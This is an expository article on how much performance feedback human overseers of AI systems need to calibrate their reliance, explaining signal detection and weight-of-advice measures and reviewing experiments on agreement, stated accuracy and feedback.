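# How much performance feedback human overseers need to calibrate their reliance on AI

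## What calibrated reliance is and how to measure it

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer reviews each of an AI system's outputs and decides whether to accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Hospitals, courts and companies use oversight because AI systems make mistakes and because a person, unlike software, can be held accountable for a decision. The European Union's AI Act calls for it in high-stakes applications. Oversight works only if the overseer accepts correct outputs and changes or rejects wrong ones. Overseers may do this better with performance feedback, which is information about how often, or on which cases, the AI or the overseer was right.

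At an insurance company, an AI system might read each claim and mark it "pay" or "refuse", leaving a claims examiner to confirm or reverse the mark. Confirming a wrong mark is over-reliance, and reversing a right one is under-reliance. Suppose the system marks a claim "pay" because it missed that the repair invoice is dated a week before the accident. An examiner who reads the invoice will reverse the mark. An examiner who sees "pay" and closes the file shows what the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias, which is using an automated cue as a substitute for looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Over-reliance has other causes too, since an examiner can read every page carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

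*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s on her work with Mosier, describes a flight simulation that measured the effect. Eighty students each flew eight short flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge running into its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. On six events the aid stayed silent, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students without it. On another six the aid recommended an action that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed the bad recommendation an average of 3.92 times. A total score can rise even when the errors that oversight is meant to catch also increase. In this experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against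 83.7 for students without it, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong.

Experience offers little protection against automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments, found the bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

The claims examiner can receive different amounts of feedback about past performance. With no feedback, the examiner never learns how any claim turned out. The company could instead provide an overall accuracy figure ("the system is right on 80% of claims"). It could also break accuracy down by kind of case, with separate figures for windscreen and injury claims, or for claims wrongly paid and claims wrongly refused. Or it could give case-level feedback, telling the examiner after a decision what the correct answer was, either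 for a sample of claims or for every one. The correct answer is the claim's verified outcome, such as the result of a full investigation.

Experiments on AI advice use different levels of feedback, often without drawing attention to the difference. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets that cover several of these levels. People who judged whether book and beer reviews were positive learned after each one whether they had been correct. People who predicted rearrests learned the true outcome for the first 14 of 40 offenders, but got no feedback once the AI's predictions began. Dermatologists who looked for melanoma saw the AI's sensitivity (the share of melanomas it catches) and specificity (the share of harmless moles it clears). The rate at which people accept AI advice in one of these set-ups may not hold in another. Experiments have to test whether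 more feedback improves reliance, since the answer doesn't follow from the definitions.

### Who is more likely to be right on this case

Calibrated reliance means accepting the AI's output when, and only when, it is more likely to be right than one's own judgment. It therefore depends on the overseer's accuracy as well as the AI's.

Suppose the AI is right on 80% of claims, the examiner working alone is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 claims, they will disagree on 38. The AI will be right on 24 of those (0.8 × 0.3) and the examiner on 14 (0.2 × 0.7). An examiner who knows nothing about a claim except that the two disagree should therefore side with the AI, which is right in 63% of disagreements. A veteran who is right on 90% of claims would disagree with the same AI on 26, and the AI would be right on only 8 of those, or 31%. With no other information about the claim,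 the veteran should therefore overrule the AI.

Averages over all disputes are also only a starting point for deciding whom to trust on a particular claim. The weaker examiner should still overrule the AI on the claim with the misdated invoice, having seen something decisive that the AI missed. Even the veteran might do better to defer to the AI on a claim that depends on a pattern across thousands of earlier files.

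Calibrated reliance is defined by how likely the AI is to be right, but over-reliance and under-reliance are counted by whether it was right. An examiner who accepts a mark that was 90% likely to be right has made no error of judgment if it turns out to be wrong, but the claim still counts as a case of over-reliance. Even perfectly calibrated overseers will have some cases of both, so a single bad outcome is poor evidence about an overseer's calibration. Distinguishing calibrated overseers from others requires rates over many cases.

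### Two acceptance rates, and what follows from them

A useful record of an overseer's behaviour starts with two rates: how often the overseer accepts the AI's output when it is right (H), and how often they accept it when it is wrong (F). The rate of under-reliance is 100% minus H, and the rate of over-reliance is F.

Consider 100 claims on which the AI gets 80 right. There are only two possible answers, so reversing a wrong mark always produces the correct one. Three overseers check all 100:

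| Overseer | Accepts of the 80 right outputs | Accepts of the 20 wrong outputs | Agreement with the AI | Correct final decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 84% | 80 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| B | 78 (97.5%) | 18 (90%) | 96% | 80 | 0.68 | −1.62 |
| C | 76 (95%) | 6 (30%) | 82% | 90 | 2.17 | −0.56 |

A keeps 72 right marks and reverses 8 wrong ones, for 80 correct decisions. B keeps 78 and reverses 2, also for 80. Their totals match because B accepts six more right marks than A but also six more wrong ones. Someone who confirmed all 100 marks unread would score 80 too, so A's and B's reviews add nothing to the total. C keeps 76 and reverses 14, for 90 correct decisions. Only C is good enough at discrimination, or telling the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones, to beat the AI alone.

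The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick a signal out of noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of an AI system as a task of this kind. The model assumes that each output leaves the overseer with an impression of how sound it is. Right outputs leave a better impression on average than wrong ones, but the two sets overlap, and the model draws them as two bell curves of equal width. The overseer accepts every output whose impression lies above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The response threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the acceptance rates, in the form that Berger and colleagues use:

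d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. For overseer A, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. A d′ of zero means the overseer accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. A negative c means the overseer leans towards accepting outputs, and a positive c means the overseer leans towards rejecting them.

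The best place for the threshold depends on how often the AI is right and on what the errors cost. In the standard result, the overseer should accept when the evidence favours "the AI is right" over "the AI is wrong" by a ratio of more than

[P(wrong) / P(right)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a wrong acceptance) / (value of a correct acceptance + cost of a wrong rejection)].

If the AI is right on 80 claims in 100 and all the stakes are equal, this ratio comes to 0.25. The examiner should then confirm a mark unless the evidence against it is stronger than four to one. If the only stakes are the harms from errors, and a wrong acceptance does four times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the ratio rises to 1 and the examiner should decide by whichever way the evidence leans. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with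 AI, defines over-reliance as setting this threshold too leniently for the stakes.

Adjusting the threshold alone gains little, though. With A's sensitivity and equal stakes, the best possible threshold would yield about 82 correct decisions, compared with the 80 A makes now and the 90 C makes. In this model, an overall accuracy figure can help the overseer decide where to put the threshold, but d′ rises only if the overseer reads the cases better or has better evidence. If the misdated invoice is missing from the file, the overseer can't catch the claim by changing the threshold.

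Many researchers count a caught error as the "hit", whereas the formulas above count an accepted right output, so their published values of c have the opposite sign, though d′ is unchanged. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, which happens often because a test may include only a few wrong outputs. The usual correction adds one half to each count and one to each total, so that H becomes (right outputs accepted + 0.5) / (right outputs + 1). This correction can mislead when right outputs far outnumber wrong ones. Someone who accepted all 100 marks in the example would get a d′ of about 0.5 without distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones at all.

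### Switching and weight of advice

The acceptance rates don't show whether an examiner who confirms a "pay" mark deferred to the system or reached the same view alone. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) conclude that a case provides no evidence about reliance when the person's own first judgment matches the AI's. To measure reliance, the experimenter has to collect a judgment before showing the AI's output and then look at the cases where the two differ.

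In a yes/no task, each of those cases has one of four outcomes. If the overseer was wrong and the AI right, switching is correct and staying is under-reliance. If the overseer was right and the AI wrong, staying is correct and switching is over-reliance. Researchers use these outcomes to calculate two scores. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct switches among the cases where switching was correct, and relative self-reliance is the share of correct stays among the cases where staying was correct. In a yes/no task, relative AI reliance equals H and relative self-reliance equals 1 − F, both restricted to disputed cases, so d′ and c can be calculated as before. This correspondence no longer holds with three or more possible answers, because an overseer can reject a wrong output and still choose a wrong answer.

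Berger and colleagues applied this to their ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, news headlines and other material. (For the datasets without a first judgment from each person, they estimated switching from the difference between groups with and without advice.) The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of those where it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which means that people distinguished right advice from wrong only weakly and leaned towards their own first answer, even though the AI was more accurate on average.

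This is under-reliance, whereas Skitka's students over-relied. The procedure may partly explain the difference, because many of the people in the pooled data, unlike the students, had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived. An organisation that wants to know whether its overseers over-rely or under-rely has to measure them in the procedure they will use on the job.

For numerical judgments the usual measure is weight of advice:

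weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |AI's estimate − initial estimate|

An examiner who estimates a repair at €2,000, sees the AI's estimate of €3,000 and settles on €2,600 has a weight of advice of 600 / 1,000 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means that the examiner ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the examiner's first estimate is the same as the AI's. It also uses absolute values, so an examiner who moves away from the advice and ends at €1,400 gets 0.6 too. Because it measures only how far people move, it has to be computed separately for good and bad advice to show whether they move when they should.

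### Agreement rates and trust scores

Many studies and workplaces instead report how often people agree with the AI or how much they say they trust it. These measures are simpler, but neither can replace the ones above.

In the table, C has the lowest agreement rate of the three overseers and the best results. An overseer with A's agreement rate of 84% could make as few as 64 correct decisions out of 100, by accepting all 20 wrong marks, or as many as 96, by accepting all 80 right ones. A rise in agreement after a change to the screen or the training is equally ambiguous. The share of disputed cases in which people switch to the AI's answer excludes cases where they would have agreed anyway, but it still combines good switches with bad ones.

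Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*, which gave this field much of its vocabulary, defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. A person may trust a system but not use it because they lack the time or the benefit is not worth the effort. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance. In Skitka's study, the monitoring aid was right 94% of the time. Students who used it estimated its reliability at only about 82%, yet followed its wrong recommendations in nearly two cases out of three. Their questionnaires alone would have suggested that they trusted the aid too little.

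Lee and See also distinguish calibration from resolution. Calibration is how well a person's level of trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how finely that trust varies with the system's capability. A person can have the right level of trust on average but poor resolution, much as an overseer can have a sensible threshold but a low d′.

Researchers have moved towards measuring behaviour in recent years, but they have not settled on which measure to use. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or something similar. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Of the 22 experiments, sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported agreement rates, and about ten used the pair of relative reliance scores. Twenty also collected subjective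 ratings such as trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis warn that these do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

### More acceptance without better discrimination

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) shows how an accuracy score can improve for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, whether 16 listings were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three automotive experts had set the correct answers. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1, a language model, based on both the photographs and the technical specifications. The researchers picked the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 12 of each person's 16.

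One group saw only the model's overall advice. A second also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. A third saw the overall advice with a written explanation, and a fourth saw everything. The extra detail was meant to warn people to look harder when the photographs and specifications conflicted.

Accuracy rose from 61.8% in the group with the least information, which saw only the overall advice, to 66.9% in the group with the most. The first group accepted the advice in 67.8% of cases when it was right and 56.2% when it was wrong. The second group accepted it in 77.4% and 64.6%. Calculated from these group rates, d′ is about 0.3 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, while c moves from −0.3 to −0.6. The main difference was that the second group accepted advice more readily, which raised accuracy because the advice was right three times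 out of four. Accepting every piece of advice would have raised accuracy further, to 75%.

The effect of showing the separate conclusions came entirely from listings where they matched. On those listings, it raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the rate at which people overruled wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. By design, the advice was no more accurate on these listings than on the others, so a match was no evidence that the advice was right, but people treated it as confirmation. Where the conclusions from photographs and specifications conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing.

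Explanations did somewhat better. They raised acceptance of right advice by about five points, while the rate of overruling wrong advice fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. This still doesn't show that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on right advice could not be distinguished from their effect on wrong advice. Each person saw only four wrong pieces of advice, so the study could have missed modest gains in error detection. Mishra and colleagues also point out that participants never learned the correct answers, so they could not find out whether a clash was worth heeding.

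### Relying too much, or relying on the wrong cases

Signal detection theory separates a person's tendency to accept AI outputs from their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but it does not show how much each affects results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures these effects. It starts from a contradiction in how reliance is usually described. When a person with AI advice does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, this looks like under-reliance. Yet when researchers count the errors, they often find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong outputs, which is over-reliance by definition.

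One framework defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's output when it differs from the person's own judgment. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. The person's shortfall in performance has two parts. Reliance loss is what even the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to accept the AI's output as often as the person does. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from accepting the output in the wrong cases.

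The examiner who is right on 70% of claims illustrates the two kinds of loss. Out of 100 claims, the AI and the examiner agree and are right on 56, agree and are wrong on 6, and disagree on 38, of which the AI gets 24 right. If the files contain enough to settle every dispute, the ideal decision-maker sides with the AI on exactly those 24 claims and makes 94 correct decisions. If the examiner instead sides with the AI on all 38 disputed claims, 80 decisions are correct. Nobody who sided with the AI that often could do better, so the 14 lost claims are all reliance loss. Suppose instead that the examiner sides with the AI on 24 disputed claims, but the AI is right on only 16 of them. The result is 78 correct decisions, fewer than if the examiner had always followed the AI. The examiner sided with the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker would, so all 16 lost claims are discrimination loss.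 Advice to trust the system a little less would have helped in the first case but not in the second.

To compare experiments with different tasks, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the ideal and the better of "always the AI" and "always the person", which is 14 claims here. The ideal is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written texts, because one can always claim in hindsight that the details of a case showed the right choice. This inflates the estimate of what people could have achieved. To check their conclusions, they grouped similar cases, which gives a more cautious estimate, and the conclusions held.

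One reanalysis looked at an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did accept the advice more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right on 87% of the reviews and people on their own did barely better than chance, so even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing over always following the AI. In a task like that, feedback that helps people judge when to follow the AI can hardly improve their performance.

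## What overseers do when they get no feedback

An examiner who never learns how any claim turned out still has some evidence about the AI system. Some of its marks will conflict with what the examiner knows, and others will match conclusions the examiner had already reached. After a few hundred claims, the examiner might have a fair idea of how good the system is. This depends mostly on how much the examiner knows about the claims and whether the examiner and the AI make the same mistakes.

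### Five conversations with a right or wrong adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on what people do without feedback. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Students got about 49% right, no better than guessing. Each person then discussed five of the questions with a language model by text message, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again.

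The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The last three columns show how many participants switched, grouped by how often the model had argued for the right answer in the first four conversations.

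| Experiment and participants | Adviser | Correct answers shown | Always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 420 students | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
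| 4: 263 online adults | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, students who saw the correct answers followed a reliable adviser more than an unreliable one. In the second, students who didn't see the answers followed the model about 89% of the time, regardless of how accurate it had been. However, the two experiments ran at different times, and both used a fifth question the student had felt very unsure about, so students had little knowledge of their own to justify rejecting the advice.

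The third experiment dealt with both problems. It randomly assigned students to see the correct answers or not, and its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). On that question, the model now always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had seen the correct answers, 67% gave way to a model that had been right four times and 21% to one that had been wrong four times. Among students who had not, the figures were 38% and 48%. With about 50 people in each group, each figure is uncertain by 11 to 14 points either way. The gap with feedback is far too large to be chance, but the reversed gap without feedback could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an adviser more persuasive. The experiment found no sign that students without feedback took the model's record into account, though groups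 this small could have missed a modest effect.

After four good conversations with the adviser, 67% of the students who received feedback gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of, compared with 38% of those who received none. Feedback was associated with more over-reliance when a reliable adviser made its first mistake, but with less over-reliance on an adviser that was always wrong. Deferring to an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, and the students had learned something useful about how readily to accept its answers, but they had not learned to tell which answers were wrong.

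Other students in the third experiment got a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did (17% versus 42% overall). As with conversations, the adviser's record mattered when students saw the correct answers and made no detectable difference when they didn't. Rapport built up in conversation therefore isn't needed to explain the effect of a good record.

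The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants assigned an answer to argue for. A good record helped GPT-5 a great deal but hardly helped the human advisers. One possible reason is that the humans often argued badly even for the right answer. They made a false statement in 35% of those conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Everyone who had to decide saw the correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether adults outside a university would do better than students without seeing them.

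People seem to begin with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors confirmed, which can't happen if nobody confirms the errors. In the study's first conversation, before the adviser had any record, 83% of people who disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. After four right answers, the figure for GPT-5 was 90%, a rise that could be chance. After a mixed record, it was 55%.

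### Catching an error without distrusting its source

Students without feedback caught some of the model's errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, which covered questions they felt sure about, they switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet students who had just heard four wrong answers were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation than students who had heard four right ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

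People's ratings of the model reflected its accuracy slightly better than their reliance on it did. In the second experiment, students rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often the model had been wrong. They gave the model that was always right a 3.0 and the one that was always wrong a 4.0, but followed both equally often.

People's ability to catch even single errors depended on their confidence. Across all four experiments, people who began 50% sure of their answer were almost as easy to persuade of a false answer as a true one. Those who began 90% sure were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy: 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly but were no better at resisting the model.

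These experiments are a hard test in some ways. The researchers told the model to argue for wrong answers as persuasively as it could, whereas most AI errors are unintentional. They didn't pay participants for accuracy, and five short conversations gave participants little time to learn. An overseer who checks the same kind of output for months has much more experience to draw on.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

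When people can't see whether an AI is right, many judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with 301 online workers. The workers read profiles from real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final prediction, without ever being told the correct answer.

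The first 20 cases were ones where at least 80% of people in a pilot study had given the same answer and felt confident about it. This majority answer was right on 14 cases and wrong on 6. The researchers then set the model's predictions to match the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, while keeping the number of correct predictions at 14. The model with 100% agreement repeated all six of the majority's errors. The model with 40% agreement got those six cases right but made six errors that most people would have avoided.

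To measure reliance, the study then showed every group the same ten predictions, on further cases about which people felt unsure. Workers who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's prediction more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. They followed it more whether it was right or wrong. They also rated the model as more accurate, competent and reliable, although all three models had been equally accurate.

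Judging by agreement is not foolish. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the relation for a task with two possible answers. If the person is right with probability a, the adviser with probability b, and their errors are unrelated, then

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

The examiner from the previous section, who is right on 70% of claims, will agree 62% of the time with a system that is right on 80%, and 66% of the time with one that is right on 90%. As long as the examiner beats chance, more agreement means a better system. But the signal is weak, because ten points of accuracy add only four points of agreement. The examiner would need roughly 1,200 claims with each system to distinguish the two reliably. An examiner who mistook the agreement rate for the accuracy rate would also underrate both systems. They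 could never discover that either system was more accurate than they are, because even a perfect system would agree with them only 70% of the time.

Overseers can better estimate a system's accuracy by taking their own confidence into account. If an examiner is certain that a claim is fraudulent and the system marks it "pay", the system is probably wrong, but if the examiner is guessing, they learn almost nothing from the disagreement. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people give more weight to agreement and disagreement on cases they feel sure about. A person whose confidence is well founded can then learn that an adviser is more accurate than they are, because such an adviser will agree with them on nearly all the cases they are sure of.

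All of this fails when the person and the AI make the same errors. Suppose an insurer trains a system on its examiners' past decisions, and the system picks up their mistakes. It might agree with our examiner on 65 of the 70 claims the examiner gets right and on 25 of the 30 the examiner gets wrong. The system would then agree with the examiner on 90 of the 100 claims but be right on only 70. A system with unrelated errors that is right on 90 claims would agree with the examiner on only 66. An examiner who never sees the correct answers would prefer the worse system, and more experience would strengthen that preference.

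In practice, cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets and looked at cases where one person and the AI disagreed, then checked how a second person, who had seen neither answer, judged the same case. The second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but disagreed with it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the second person would have been right equally often in both situations.

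The used-car buyers studied by Mishra and colleagues made a similar mistake. They took a match between the model's two conclusions as confirmation, but one model produced both and can make the same error in each.

### What changes when people learn the overall accuracy

Lu and Yin's second experiment, with 466 workers, added one piece of feedback. After the first 20 cases, the workers saw how many the model had got right. The researchers set this accuracy at 50% or 80% and, separately, agreement with the majority at 50% or 80%.

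Workers now relied more on the model with the higher accuracy, by about a third of a standard deviation, and past agreement no longer had a detectable effect on its own. With the 80% model, workers who had often disagreed with it relied on it slightly more than those who had mostly agreed, although that difference could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that the accuracy figure made the workers who had often disagreed doubt themselves. The arithmetic supports this, because someone who disagreed with the model on 10 of 20 cases and then learns that it was right on 16 can have been right on at most 14, whereas someone who agreed with it on 16 could have been right on all 20.

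Among workers who learned that the model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed more with it still rated it as more competent and reliable, but they didn't follow it more.

### Whether the agreement comes on easy or hard cases

A third experiment by Lu and Yin, with 402 workers and again no feedback, varied whether people felt sure or unsure about the cases on which they agreed and disagreed with the model. The model was right on 10 of the 12 opening cases in every group. The groups still differed in how often they agreed with the model, so the analysis covers only the 308 workers who had agreed with it on eight cases or fewer. Selecting workers after the fact makes the result less reliable.

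People relied on the AI less after disagreeing with it on cases they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases where they agreed with it. If they had been unsure about most of those, the disagreement had no detectable effect. This is worrying for oversight by people who are unsure of their own judgment. A new examiner who finds most claims difficult may ignore the warning sign when they disagree with the AI on one of the few easy claims.

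Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) mostly failed to reproduce the agreement effect in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*. They asked 493 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. The first 15 cases included 10 hard ones, on which the algorithm matched the worker's own prediction 9 times, 5 times or once, depending on the group. In the next 15 cases, workers who had seen the most agreement relied on the algorithm no more than those who had seen the least. Medium agreement raised reliance somewhat compared with low agreement, but only among workers who had received no feedback. More agreement also made these workers more confident in their own predictions.

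This fits the idea that confidence matters, because the researchers varied agreement only on cases where people had little confidence. Workers were right on just 45% of the hard cases, so their agreement with the algorithm on those cases gave almost no information about its accuracy. Workers also saw the algorithm's probability of re-arrest and read in the instructions that these probabilities were well calibrated, so they had less need to guess how good the algorithm was. The effect in Lu and Yin's first experiment probably depends on people having firm opinions and little other information.

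### Advisers whose quality people could partly track

Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments are the best evidence that people can judge an adviser without feedback. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and decided which held more. A program adjusted the difficulty so that each participant answered correctly about 71% of the time. An adviser, represented by a photograph and a recorded voice, then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer and their confidence. Half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The other half got no feedback on individual answers, though both groups saw their accuracy after each block.

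In the first experiment, 46 people each completed 100 trials with each of four advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. One adviser in each pair was never wrong when she sounded sure. People without feedback moved further towards the answers of the more accurate advisers, and of those whose confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Their ratings of trust showed the same pattern, but only weakly. The experiment found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, but with 23 people in each group, it could have been too small to detect one.

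In that experiment, the advisers' errors were unrelated to the participants' own, so agreement was linked to accuracy. The second experiment, with 46 new people, set accuracy and agreement separately. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, because she repeated most of their mistakes. She agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong than when they were right, so her agreement was a reason for them to doubt their answer. People without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. They shifted their answers a little more for accurate advisers, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy had the largest effect on both trust ratings and shifts in answers, although people still favoured advisers who agreed with them.

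A third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, used three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often overall. One agreed mainly when people were already sure. Without feedback, people trusted her more than an adviser whose agreement had nothing to do with their confidence. She told people little that they didn't already believe, and with feedback they trusted her the least of the three.

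In another study, *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people who tried to spot computer-generated faces agreed more with a 90% accurate model than with a 60% accurate one, even when the researchers falsely described the better model as 60% accurate. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people can track a model's accuracy without feedback, because anyone who beats chance will agree more with a better model even without relying on it. A person who is right 60% of the time alone would match the better model on 58% of cases and the worse one on 52%.

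### Why the results differ

Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could partly tell good advisers from bad, but the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments could not. Much of the difference comes from how much people could learn about an adviser's accuracy from how often it agreed with them. In the dot task, the formula predicts about 62% agreement with an 80% accurate adviser and 54% with a 60% accurate one. That gap is hard to detect over 100 trials, and the effects were correspondingly small. Jones and colleagues removed the gap altogether. In their first four conversations, the students' own answers were right exactly half the time, and the model agreed with them exactly half the time whether it was always right or always wrong, so the students could not have worked out which model they had by counting agreements.

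The tasks also differed in whether people could trust their own confidence. People who feel sure about which box holds more dots are usually right, but the first four conversations used questions that students had answered very confidently, half of them wrongly. Someone who judged the model by those answers would have learned nothing about it or been misled.

The number of cases matters too, since four conversations are far fewer than 100 trials. The dot-counters could also compare advisers side by side. Jones and colleagues add that an implausible answer may seem reasonable when the model can give arguments for it. That can't be the whole reason, because students without feedback also didn't learn from the record of one-line hints, which came with no argument.

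Overseers without feedback may also find it easier to recognise poor advice when the answer is a date or an amount rather than a "yes" or "no". Jones and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people were asked for the dates of historical events and could recognise poor advisers without feedback. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, even to someone who doesn't know the exact year. A wrong "yes" or "no" reveals much less about the adviser's reliability. An examiner may therefore notice that a system's repair estimates are absurd long before noticing that its "pay" marks are wrong.

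### When the overseer's own knowledge can replace feedback

A designer can rely on the overseer's knowledge when the overseer can check an output directly. A claims examiner, for example, can tell without feedback that the system was wrong about an invoice dated before the accident. But the designer shouldn't assume that catching ten such errors will make the examiner more careful with the next claim, where the error is harder to see. The students who rejected wrong answers in one conversation still followed the same model in the next.

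Judging the system as a whole requires more of the overseer. Overseers can use how often they agree with the AI as a proxy for its accuracy if they are well above chance on their own, are usually right when they feel sure, and make different mistakes from the AI's. They also need many cases, and they should reach their own view before they see the output, or some of the agreement will come from the AI's influence on them. An experienced radiographer checking a system for gross errors in positioning might meet these conditions. A junior examiner checking a system trained on senior colleagues' decisions probably would not, and neither would anyone who uses an AI because they can't answer the questions themselves.

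Overseers' stated confidence and their rate of agreement with the AI look the same whether overseer and AI are both right or both wrong. To find out which is true, someone has to obtain the correct answers to at least some cases and score both the overseer's unaided judgments and the AI's outputs against them.

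## Giving one overall accuracy figure, for the AI and for the overseer

The easiest feedback for an insurer to give its examiners is a single accuracy figure, such as "the system is right on 80% of claims". The insurer checks a batch of past claims once, works out the share that the system marked correctly, and puts the result on the screen or in the instructions. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, a figure like this was enough to stop people from judging a model by how often it agreed with them. Other experiments have tested how much such a figure changes reliance, and whether the change lasts once people see how the model performs.

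### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the largest of these tests, with 1,994 American online workers and the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later used. On each of 40 cases, workers made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their own. Some workers were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. All workers saw the same model predictions, so differences in reliance had to come from the accuracy figure.

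Over the first 20 cases, workers who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than the others. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had no clear effect compared with giving no figure. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often workers switched. Paying some workers ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

Each worker then saw their own score and the model's for those 20 cases, but still did not learn which predictions had been right. The model's score was 80% for everyone. Over the remaining 20 cases, the figure from the instructions accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching. Every group agreed with the model more than before, even the workers who had expected 95% and saw 80%.

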